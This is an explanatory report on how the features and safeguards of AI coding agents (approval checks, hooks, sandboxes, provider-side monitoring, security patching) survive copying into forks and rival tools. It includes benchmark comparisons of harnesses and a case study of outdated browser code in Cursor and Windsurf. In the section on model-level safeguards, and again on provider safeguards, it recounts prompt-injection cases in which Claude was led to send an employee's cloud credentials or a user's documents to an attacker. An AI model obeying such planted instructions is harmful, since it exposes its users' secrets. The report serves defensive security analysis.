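# How features and safeguards of AI coding tools spread to competitors and open-source forks

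## What a coding tool consists of and where its safeguards sit

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and test software on a user's behalf. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anysphere's code editor, Cursor. Each combines a language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that reads files, edits code and runs commands. When such a tool works on a repository (the folder holding a project's code and its history) and takes many steps on its own, it is a coding agent. Everything in a coding agent apart from the model is its harness, which some writers call scaffolding.

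Companies and volunteers copy one another's harnesses, in whole or in part. Some harnesses are open source, so anyone may read the code and reuse it under a licence. Others are closed, and rivals imitate what they can see. A copy may have the original's features but lack its safeguards, meaning any measures that stop or limit harm from a coding agent. Whether a safeguard carries over depends largely on where it sits, because copying the source code reproduces only some parts of a coding tool.

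### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a user asks Codex CLI to fix a shop's website, where the last item on each page of the catalogue appears again at the top of the next. The harness first assembles the prompt, which is the text the model will receive. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt contains the standing instructions for that model, a list of tools the model may ask for, a description of what commands may touch and when to ask permission, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The harness then sends the prompt to a server that runs the model.

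The model can only reply with a final answer or a tool call; it cannot open a file or start a program itself. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something. For example, the model's first reply might be a request to run the project's tests through the shell, the program that takes typed commands.

Before running a proposed action, the harness applies an approval check, which is the rule or prompt that decides whether the action runs, is refused or goes to the user. For instance, a rule in Codex can allow a harmless command such as "git status" and send others to the user. Two further stages, hooks and approval reviewers, are common. A hook is a user's own script that the harness runs at a set point, such as before every tool call, and it can block the action. An approval reviewer is a language model that judges the action in place of the user, or before the harness asks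 the user. If none of these decides, the harness shows the user a yes-or-no question.

If the command is approved, the shell runs the tests inside a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on which files, processes and network addresses a command can reach. A typical setting allows writing only inside the project folder and blocks network access. The approval check judges a command before it runs, mostly from its text, so it could miss a line inside a test file that deletes the user's photographs. The sandbox applies while the command runs, regardless of its text.

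The harness captures the output, such as one failing test, adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Over the next few rounds, the model requests the catalogue file, proposes an edit and requests another test run. The cycle stops when the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

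A coding tool doesn't need much code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small teaching agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python in a program of 1,471 lines. Ark also shows that a rule can be either an instruction to the model or a check in code. During development, the model sometimes changed files it had never read, so Valente added a sentence to the instructions forbidding this. That instruction works only as far as the model obeys it. In contrast, Ark uses ordinary code to confine its file tools to a temporary copy of the project. The code checks each path and rejects any that lead outside the copy, whether or not the model obeys its instructions.

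Even an enforced limit may cover less than a user assumes. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for linking agents to external tools and data, have to supply their own guardrails.

### What counts as a harness, and what is in one

Writers define the harness differently. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) counts everything except the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly wide definition, listing parts such as tools, sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails, and treats tools and the surrounding environment as separate components. The wide definition suits the study of copying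 better, since someone who copies the source code gets the tools and the guardrails together. It is also useful to separate the harness from the platform, as *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) does. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users, and someone who copies the source code does not get it.

A stricter definition comes from de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*. A system qualifies if it meets four conditions while a task is running:

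1. it keeps up a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
2. it gives the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself;
3. it manages what enters and leaves the model's context, the text the model can take into account at one time;
4. it has at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

The fourth condition puts a safeguard of some kind into the definition itself, but the bar is low. A cap on the number of steps would clear it, and so would a spending limit. A program can be a harness in de Macedo's full sense and still let the model delete whatever it likes on the user's disk. (The word also has an older use, for software that runs an agent against a set of test tasks and scores the results. That is an evaluation harness and a different thing.)

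Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same seven internal subsystems in all of them, though sometimes in very minimal form. The eleven include Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, the open-source projects OpenHands and Aider, and Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately simple research tool from Princeton and Stanford.

| Subsystem | What it does | A minimal form | An elaborate form |
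|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions and decides when to stop | Mini-SWE-Agent: a plain loop around one tool | OpenHands: a stored log of events, with several actions at once |
| Model connection | Assembles the prompt and talks to the model's provider | Mini-SWE-Agent: one library call and one template | Gemini CLI: a classifier that picks a model for each request |
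| Tools and actions | Defines and carries out what the agent can do | Mini-SWE-Agent: shell commands only | Claude Code: 43 separate tools |
| Memory and context | Rations what the model sees and keeps knowledge between sessions | Mini-SWE-Agent: the full history, never trimmed | Codex: a background agent that compiles notes from past sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs consent and what is forbidden; isolates commands | Mini-SWE-Agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, an approval reviewer and a sandbox for three operating systems |
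| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start agents of their own |
| Extensibility | Lets users add abilities through settings, hooks, plugins and MCP | Mini-SWE-Agent: a few Python interfaces | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

Coding tools vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent fits its version of all seven into a core of about 100 lines, within a source tree of about 5,000, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Barbaste and colleagues warn that line counts are not neatly comparable across programming languages, so these figures give an order of magnitude at best.

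What the extra code does matters more for copying than how much of it there is. On their reading, most of it serves safety, comfort of use and extensions, and little of it directly helps the agent complete tasks. The bare harness's reported benchmark scores are even in the same range as those of some of the large ones. If that is right, someone copying a tool could leave out much of the safety code and see no difference when testing whether the agent still fixes bugs. A large codebase also doesn't guarantee any particular protection. The open-source harness Hermes, for example, has some 642,000 lines but no operating-system sandbox of its own.

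### The four places

#### In the model

Developers train their models to refuse some requests and to be wary of others. A particular concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, but training only makes them less likely to succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmless-looking prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 attempts, because the instruction came from the user and did not look out of place.

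The training is stored in the model's parameters, which a harness repository does not contain, so someone who copies the source gets none of it. If the copy still calls the same model, the refusals remain. But a harness does not need any specific model, as de Macedo points out, and a user can connect Codex to any server that supports the right protocol. A copy connected to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, has whatever refusals that model has.

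The copier does get the written instructions. Codex keeps its instructions for each model in its public repository, so a fork contains them word for word. How well they work with another model is uncertain. Valente first ran Ark on two open-weight Qwen models, found them generally unsatisfactory, particularly at keeping to the required reply format, and later switched to a commercial model from OpenAI. Ark is one prototype, and the trouble was with format, not safety, but an instruction such as "ask before deleting" also depends on the model following instructions reliably.

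#### In the harness

Copying the source code transfers more of the harness than of any other part of the tool. Approval rules, the code that calls hooks, the default settings and the sandbox are all ordinary code, so a full copy of an open-source harness includes them. Sometimes another tool can adopt a single safeguard without copying the rest. Anthropic has published the software behind Claude Code's sandbox, and Pi, a minimal open-source harness with no built-in sandbox, can use it through an optional extension.

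Some parts of the safeguards are outside the source code, so copying the code does not copy them. Codex also loads rules from the user's own configuration folders, so a company's private list of forbidden commands is not in the repository. An approval reviewer consists of code, a policy text and a model that makes the decision. The source includes the code and the policy, but the copier has to find a model. Sandboxes rely on features of the operating system, which is why Codex needs separate mechanisms for Linux, macOS and Windows. The copied sandbox code would not work on a system with none of these features.

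This layer also depends on users, because an approval prompt protects only those who read it. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of prompts. Users of a tool that copies the prompt exactly will presumably click through it too. The number of prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added the sandbox, so a copy that has the prompts but lacks the sandbox may leave its users less protected than either figure suggests.

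#### In the provider's service

The company that runs the model can watch for abuse, filter requests and replies on its own servers, and close accounts. Anthropic lists monitoring live traffic as a defence separate from training. OpenAI's servers also set the system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt, and the Codex software installed on the user's machine does not control its content.

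None of these safeguards are in the harness's source code, so copying the code doesn't copy them. A fork's requests still pass through the same filters if they go to the original provider. If they go elsewhere, the fork's users depend on whatever safeguards the new host has set up, and there may be none if the model runs on their own computer.

Server-side safeguards also miss some attacks. Anthropic reports an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in which a planted file led the model to upload the user's documents to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The company put the fix on the user's machine because the server cannot distinguish such a request from one sent by any other program. A developer who drops a check when copying the harness, expecting the provider to catch the problem, may find that the provider cannot detect it.

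#### In the maintenance of the product

The last place is the repair process, which is easy to overlook because it is an activity. Outsiders report flaws, developers fix them, and users install the new version. Several reports to Anthropic concerned Claude Code acting on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic changed the tool so that it waits for the user's agreement first.

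A copy of a coding tool includes every fix made up to the day it was copied. It gets later fixes only if someone brings them over from the original project, which programmers call upstream. Patch lag is the time between a security fix upstream and its release in a copy. Adoption lag is the time between a new feature's first release in one product and its release in another. The copy also doesn't come with the original's channel for reporting flaws or the staff who answer reports. Someone who finds a flaw may write to the original company and never learn that the copy exists.

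Fixes are harder to carry over to copies written from scratch, which may share no code with the original. Their developers must learn of the flaw, then work out whether their own version has it. New code can also introduce new flaws. In Anthropic's experience, the standard isolation software held up, but a network filter the company had written itself failed.

### Five routes, and a test for what survives

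Copying happens by five main routes.

- A fork starts from a copy of another project's source code and then develops separately, as Alibaba's Qwen Code did from Gemini CLI.
- A reimplementation reproduces another product's behaviour in new code: Claude Code kept some tools out of the prompt until the model searched for them, and Codex and Hermes later built versions of their own.
- A shared format lets one product use what people made for another, such as a skill, a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions (and sometimes scripts) that an agent loads when needed; Barbaste and colleagues found support for skills in nine of their eleven harnesses and for MCP in eight.
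- Leaked source is code that the owner did not mean to publish, like the Claude Code source exposed in March 2026, on which a community project called Claw Code drew for its own version.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so it copies the behaviour of a model and leaves the harness out.

In the rest of this report, a safeguard "survives" copying by any of these routes if, in the copy, it is present, on by default, about as effective as in the original, and kept up to date.

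In an invented example, a small company forks an open-source coding agent whose sandbox is on by default. The fork keeps all the sandbox code, so the safeguard is present and a comparison chart would list it. But after customers complained that they could not download packages with the network cut off, the company switched the sandbox off by default and explained in the manual how to enable it. The safeguard therefore fails the second condition. For a careful customer who turns it on, the sandbox is only partly effective, because it confines shell commands but not the programs started by a build tool the company has added. In May the upstream developers fix a flaw that let commands write outside the project folder. The fork includes the fix in September, a patch lag of four months during which the flaw is public and the careful customer is exposed to it.

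A faithful copy of a safeguard can fail the second condition, because some safeguards are off by default in the original tool too. Barbaste and colleagues, for example, describe Claude Code's sandbox as something the user has to switch on. The original's default setting therefore has to be recorded beside the copy's, so that the copier isn't blamed for a choice the original's developers made.

The four conditions also differ in how hard they are to check. A reader with the source code can usually establish whether a safeguard is present and what its default is. Checking effectiveness requires attacking the original and the copy in the same way and comparing the results. Maintenance can be judged only from the record of releases, which must cover some months to be informative.

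## How much ability a copied harness carries

Researchers can measure how much a coding agent's score changes when the same model runs in a different harness, but they can't assign the harness a fixed share of the agent's ability, because the agent needs both model and harness to do anything. The natural comparison for a copied harness is a free minimal one such as Mini-SWE-Agent, which the copier could have used instead.

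When strong current models fix ordinary bugs, the choice between established harnesses usually changes the score by a few points at most. The differences are far larger with some weaker models, with small context windows, and on a few unusual kinds of task.

### Measuring the harness's contribution

Let S(M, H) be the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that model M solves in harness H. To find what a new harness H1 adds to an old one, H0, a tester keeps the model, the tasks and the limits on time and tokens the same, and takes the difference:

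S(M, H1) − S(M, H0)

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how engineers at LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, changed only the harness of their coding agent. ZenML, which keeps a database of such projects, reports that the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and that its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. The new harness therefore added 13.7 percentage points, or about 12 tasks.

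Scores also vary between identical runs, because models answer partly at random. LangChain ran its agent twice with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 44.9% and 40.4%. The gain of 13.7 points is about three times that gap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the engineers were trying to raise this score, so the same changes may help less elsewhere.

### Bug fixes in a repository

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source harness, using repeated runs as their baseline. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from Python projects. They cut off the agents' internet access because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs in early trials had fetched the published fix.

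No harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with the same harness. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of up to 445 other tasks. On these, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, although Mini-SWE-Agent gives the model only a shell. The 90% interval runs from −0.9 to +1.2 points, so a large average difference is unlikely in either direction. Costs varied more. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

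A few pairings of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 9.2 points below Mini-SWE-Agent on the larger set, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it scored 1.8 points above. The Qwen deficit coincided with replies that were cut off at the output length limit, and OpenCode does not continue such replies. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, calculates this kind of dependence, called an interaction, separately from each harness's average effect and from variation between reruns. Developers who copy a harness but use a different model can't assume that the original's advantage will carry over.

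SWE-bench Verified is public, so models may have seen its solutions in training. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, avoided most of this problem by using 80 tasks from private codebases and recent programming contests. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and ran both models in deepagents, LangChain's harness for models from any provider. Compared with deepagents, the vendor's harness scored 1.25 points lower with Opus and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. The test was small, and the 95% interval for Opus runs from −10.0 to +7.5. The Opus average may also hide opposite effects, since Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on repository tasks and led by 23.7 on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and asks for a new test of it.

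His set-up is relevant to copying because he switched off the vendors' approval and sandbox layers and isolated every run in a virtual machine instead. The vendor harnesses still solved 48.8% of the tasks with Opus and 55.6% with GPT-5.5, so a harness can solve about half of these tasks without those layers. He did not run them with the layers on, so the results don't show whether the safeguards lower scores.

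GitHub tested its Copilot harness, which works with many providers' models, against Claude Code and Codex. With four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the differences in completed tasks fell within run-to-run variation, and Copilot used fewer tokens in most configurations. GitHub was testing its own product, and for the smaller benchmarks it reports the best of five runs. Still, the result agrees with the independent tests that a rival without access to the models' training can build a harness that does about as well as the model vendor's.

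Barbaste and colleagues compared the bare harness with the large ones using older figures: Mini-SWE-Agent's self-reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, against 69.1% for Codex. They warn against comparing the scores directly because the models and test conditions differed. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI's auditors had found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined, and signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

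Those faults affect Liu and Han's comparison less, because a faulty test rejects a correct solution from either harness. But a memorised solution could pass in both and hide a real difference, so Arjmandi's private tasks are a useful check despite their wide intervals.

### Longer tasks and terminal work

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compares models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of action and observation. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has several subagents propose and rate each action.

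Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the harness METR compared it with. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case it needed more, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed. These results call for caution because the products are designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help when there was no user. METR also tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit it better. Commenters in a forum thread, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, still dispute whether GPT models do better in Codex than in other harnesses.

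On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark that LangChain used, most vendor harnesses have a modest advantage over Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. The official leaderboard lists six models in both their vendor's harness and Terminus 2, and a member of the benchmark team ran all the tests.

| Model | Vendor's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
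| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI: 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code: 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code: 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code: 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI: 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI: 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of 2.0 to 2.9 points, so the smaller differences could be chance. The newer GPT-6 Astra seems to show no gap between harnesses. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists it at 87.4% in Codex CLI, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists it at 87.27% in Terminus 2. But those figures come from different evaluators, which can disagree widely. For GPT-5.5, R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives 88.0% in OpenAI's own test and about 81% in Anthropic's test with Mini-SWE-Agent. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which covers the more recent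 version, doesn't allow a comparison because it lists each model in only one harness.

Some writers have concluded from the same benchmark that the harness matters more than the model. Vaughan (2026), in *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*, points to Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 74.7% in a harness called Terminus-KIRA. Those scores predate repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, which Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May 2026. Some of those tasks had relied on outside software that later changed, some had allowed too little time or memory, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. On the repaired tasks, Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, which put Claude Code ahead. Snorkel AI's comparison gives no repaired score for Terminus-KIRA, so the corrected gap is unknown, but flaws in the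 benchmark partly caused Claude Code's low score.

Two other problems can look like harness effects. Some coding tools set the model's reasoning effort themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, so two harnesses may run the same model at different effort levels. The software that connects a harness to a benchmark can affect scores even more. Liu and Han cite a test in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

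### Where the harness makes a large difference

A harness matters a great deal when the conversation does not fit into the model's context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited the context to 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared two settings of one harness on 169 bug-fix tasks. The first setting passed on the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. It raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, a gain of 17 percentage points. Three other models also improved with the same settings. People who run a model on their own computer may well face such limits, so they have more to gain from copying good context handling than users of a large hosted model.

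The largest recent gap between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, not on coding. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context handling can evidently raise scores a lot in long interactive tasks, but the 37-point gap does not carry over to bug fixing.

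Results on long research tasks are mixed. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had agents, all using the same DeepSeek model, improve a small language model by further training. The small model gained 4.3 points on average when the agent ran in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw, but with only one run each, it is unclear how much of the difference was chance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three harness settings on AI research and development. Each model's best score out of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the models' ranking did not change.

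There is also evidence that some coding harnesses are generally better than others. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses with three models: GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6-flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Pass rates differed substantially between harnesses, and Hermes had the highest pass rate with all three models. The comparison did not include any of the leading closed models.

Barbaste and colleagues hypothesize that a loop and a few basic tools raise the score steeply, and that more harness code adds little after that. This pattern would fit most of these findings. On the evidence so far, the harness matters little for repository bug fixes with a strong model and plenty of context. It matters a lot when context is scarce, when it mishandles a particular model's replies, and probably for some long interactive tasks. On terminal tasks, switching harnesses changes the score by several points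 for some models and not at all for others.

### Which parts carry the gain

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured parts of a harness separately. They began with a bare harness whose only tool was a shell and had AI agents improve it. In each round, one agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, another analysed the failures, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round's results determined which edits were kept. All three agents used GPT-5.4 throughout. After ten rounds, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%.

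In the same test Codex scored 71.9%, only about two tasks more than the bare shell, and OpenCode and Terminus 2 scored less than the shell. Lin and colleagues then put each new component into the bare harness on its own:

| Component added | What it contained | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons about easily missed cases | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A shell of 1,364 lines that also shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
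| Middleware (code that controls the agent's steps) | A forced check before the agent finishes | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three gains total 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 of the complete harness. Lin and colleagues explain that several components push the agent towards the same final checks, so combining them wastes steps. The rules in the system prompt also relied on the other components. A rival who copied only the instructions would therefore have gained nothing here. The figures for middleware and the system prompt each amount to about two tasks, so they could easily change in another run.

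Lin and colleagues also ran the finished harness unchanged on other models, which is close to what someone copying a harness does. It added 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It added 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings.

Those gains were on the same 89 tasks used to develop the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the bare one, a difference of two tasks in 500, and used 12% fewer tokens. (Barbaste and colleagues report its score there as 71.9%, but that is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.) The copied harness thus worked with new models, but on new tasks its benefit was mainly lower token use.

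### What a copier cannot easily reproduce

A company that makes both the model and the harness can tune each to the other. Osmani argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that the later stages of training tie a model to the harness used in that training. The effect can be large in narrowly trained models. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while base models varied far less. This would matter to someone who trains an open-weight model on a coding tool's records and then runs it in a different harness.

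For leading models, the advantage looks smaller. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models scored roughly three to five points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in their vendors' harnesses than in others, which is consistent with joint tuning, but Gemini 3 Pro did better outside Google's harness. *Beyond Final Scores* gives another reason not to read too much into such gaps. Compared with its results in Claude Code, Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score was 0.055 higher in its maker's harness, which might suggest joint tuning, but it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which isn't built around any one model.

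A rival can imitate part of this tuning by writing separate code for each model. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenCode gives GPT models a different format for editing files than it gives other models. But rivals cannot match the vendor's ability to adjust the harness from its own servers on the day it releases a model. OpenAI now delivers Codex's instructions and tool settings for each model this way, so users don't have to install a new version. A fork that connects to another provider presumably misses these adjustments. No one seems to have measured how many points they add.

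Ordinary updates to the harness may matter less for ability. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that examined 35 consecutive releases of one harness. With the model held fixed, the releases brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled token use. If that is typical, a fork that stops taking upstream updates could keep solving about as many tasks with the same model. Its users would then see no drop in performance that might alert them to missing security fixes.

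## Forking: copying the code itself

A fork starts out with every safeguard in the upstream code. Whether it keeps them depends on what its developers change and how quickly they merge later upstream fixes. The best evidence comes from code editors built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), because outside researchers have compared several of these forks directly with the original.

### How a fork is made

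Suppose a company wants to sell its own AI code editor and decides to start from VS Code. Its developers would go through five steps:

1. They copy the source code from the public repository, as the licence allows.
2. They replace the name, the logo and anything else that identifies the product as Microsoft's.
3. They connect the program to their own choice of model provider, sign-in service, update server and extension store.
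4. They add features, often by editing files that came from upstream.
5. Whenever upstream releases a new version, they merge all of its changes, take only some of them, or skip it.

A fork's developers have to keep merging upstream changes, and the features they add make this harder. For example, Microsoft's developers might rewrite the file that draws the side panel after the fork's developers have edited it to add a chat window. Version-control software can't reliably combine the two edits, so someone has to do it by hand and test the result. When a fork has hundreds of such edits, moving to a new upstream version is a substantial project.

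Developers in a hurry can instead backport a fix, copying just that change into their older version. But someone has to notice each fix and judge whether the fork needs it.

The main forks among AI coding tools fall into four families:

| Upstream and its licence | Fork | First released | Fork's source code |
|---|---|---:|---|
| VS Code (MIT) | Cursor, from Anysphere | 2023 | Closed |
| VS Code (MIT) | Windsurf, from Codeium | 2024 | Closed |
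| VS Code (MIT) | Trae, from ByteDance | 2025 | Closed |
| VS Code (MIT) | Antigravity, from Google | 2025 | Closed |
| Gemini CLI (Apache 2.0) | Qwen Code, from Alibaba | 2025 | Open |
| Cline (Apache 2.0) | Roo Code | 2024 | Open |
| Roo Code (Apache 2.0) | Kilo Code | 2025 | Open |
| Aider (Apache 2.0) | aider-ce, a community project | 2025 | Open |

Windsurf has since changed owners and is now called Devin Desktop. Cognition's *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering* describes it as fully backwards-compatible with Windsurf.

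The last column matters to anyone who wants to check a safeguard. An outsider can compare Qwen Code with Gemini CLI line by line, but has to judge Cursor from the finished program, its documentation and the version numbers in its "About" window. Kilo Code's *Security Blindspots in Closed Source Forks* argues that closed forks may carry hidden security risks for users. Its author works for the maker of an open fork that competes with Cursor, and admits a possible bias.

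### Old browser code in Cursor and Windsurf

Microsoft builds VS Code with Electron, a toolkit for making desktop programs. Electron includes Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and Chromium includes V8, the component that runs JavaScript. When Google's developers fix a flaw in Chromium, the fix has to go into a new version of Electron and then into the editor. A fork's developers can wait for VS Code to adopt the new Electron or update Electron themselves.

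In October 2025, OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* reported that Cursor and Windsurf had fallen behind on Chromium updates. Cursor's last update dated from 21 March 2025, and since then public catalogues had listed at least 94 flaws in the Chromium version it used. OX sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but others can check the version numbers.

An earlier post by OX Security had found that both forks were built on VS Code 1.99.3 when Microsoft had released 1.103.2. Their version of Chromium was six major releases behind, while VS Code's was up to date. Attackers had already exploited some of the flaws in the old Chromium version against people's browsers.

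For its October study, OX picked one flaw in V8, catalogued as CVE-2025-7656, which Chromium's developers had already fixed. OX then ran the same test in four programs:

| Program | Browser code inside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An old version of VS Code | Contains the flaw | The test worked |
| The current version of VS Code | Contains the fix | The test failed |
| The latest Cursor | Outdated | The test worked |
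| The latest Windsurf | Outdated | The test worked |

The two versions of VS Code serve as controls. The old one shows that the flaw can affect desktop editors as well as browsers, and the current one shows that the update fixes it. Since the latest forks behaved like the old VS Code, the most likely cause is their outdated Chromium rather than something their developers added.

The figure of 94 counts known flaws in a component, and nobody has shown how many of them an attacker could use against Cursor. OX tested only one of them and demonstrated a crash. It argued that the same memory error could let an attacker run code, but did not show this in either editor. OX also conceded in an earlier post that a browser flaw may not apply directly to a desktop program.

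OX contacted both companies on 12 October 2025. Windsurf had not replied when OX published. Cursor first answered that a user crashing their own editor was outside the scope of its security programme. After press coverage, a Cursor employee posted a fuller statement in a forum thread titled *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The employee acknowledged that Cursor's Chromium version lagged and promised fixes for the known flaws by the end of October, but argued that the practical risk was limited because the user would have to follow a link to the attacker's page and Cursor asks for confirmation before such actions by default.

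A commenter in the thread objected that many Cursor users are not professional programmers and may not recognise a dangerous request. The objection has some merit, because Claude Code's users approve nearly every confirmation prompt, which makes such prompts a weak replacement for a missing fix.

OX's claim that users could do nothing about the problem themselves seems too strong. *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025), from Komodo Research, another security company, advised users to open links in their normal browser and to stop installing new extensions until an update arrived. These habits would reduce the danger but not fix the flaws. Komodo also noticed that Windsurf's release notes of 17 to 22 October listed newer underlying components, so although Windsurf had not answered OX, it may have updated sooner than Cursor did.

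### Measuring patch lag

Patch lag is the time between upstream's first release with a fix and the fork's first release with it. Cursor's update after the OX report is an example. Microsoft's build of VS Code 1.105.1, dated 14 October 2025, contained Chromium 138.0.7204.251. A Cursor build of 20 October still contained Chromium 132. Komodo found users' screenshots from 28 to 30 October showing the new Cursor 2.0 still with an older Chromium version. A Cursor build of 5 December had exactly the same Chromium version as Microsoft's October build.

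Cursor's developers therefore took between 14 and 52 days to catch up with that VS Code build. The range is wide because the public record doesn't include every Cursor build. The screenshots also suggest Cursor missed its end-of-October deadline, or met it only at the last moment. The lag for the V8 flaw itself could be more than 52 days, since earlier VS Code releases may already have contained the fix.

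Patch lag is different from version lag, which is how far a fork's version number is behind upstream's. A fork can have an old version number and still be safe if its developers backport the fixes. For example, Linux Compatible's *VSCodium 1.109.41146* reports that VSCodium, a community build of VS Code's open-source code, put out a release to fix a single Chromium flaw. VSCodium's developers added the fix on top of VS Code 1.109.4 instead of waiting for a newer version. If Microsoft's own 1.109.4 lacked the fix, VSCodium's users had it before some VS Code users, and the patch lag was negative.

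Cursor's version lag has varied a great deal since the OX study:

- In early 2026, Cursor 2.4.28 contained Chromium 142 when Chrome was at 144, according to a user in *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?*
- In June 2026, its VS Code base was still 1.105.1 while Microsoft had reached 1.125.0. The user who pointed this out, in *Upgrade VS Code Extension API base beyond 1.105.1*, counted roughly 20 missed releases.
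- In mid-July 2026, Cursor moved to VS Code 1.128, within about two weeks of Microsoft's release.
- On 13 October 2026, it was still at 1.128, while a user put upstream at 1.134.

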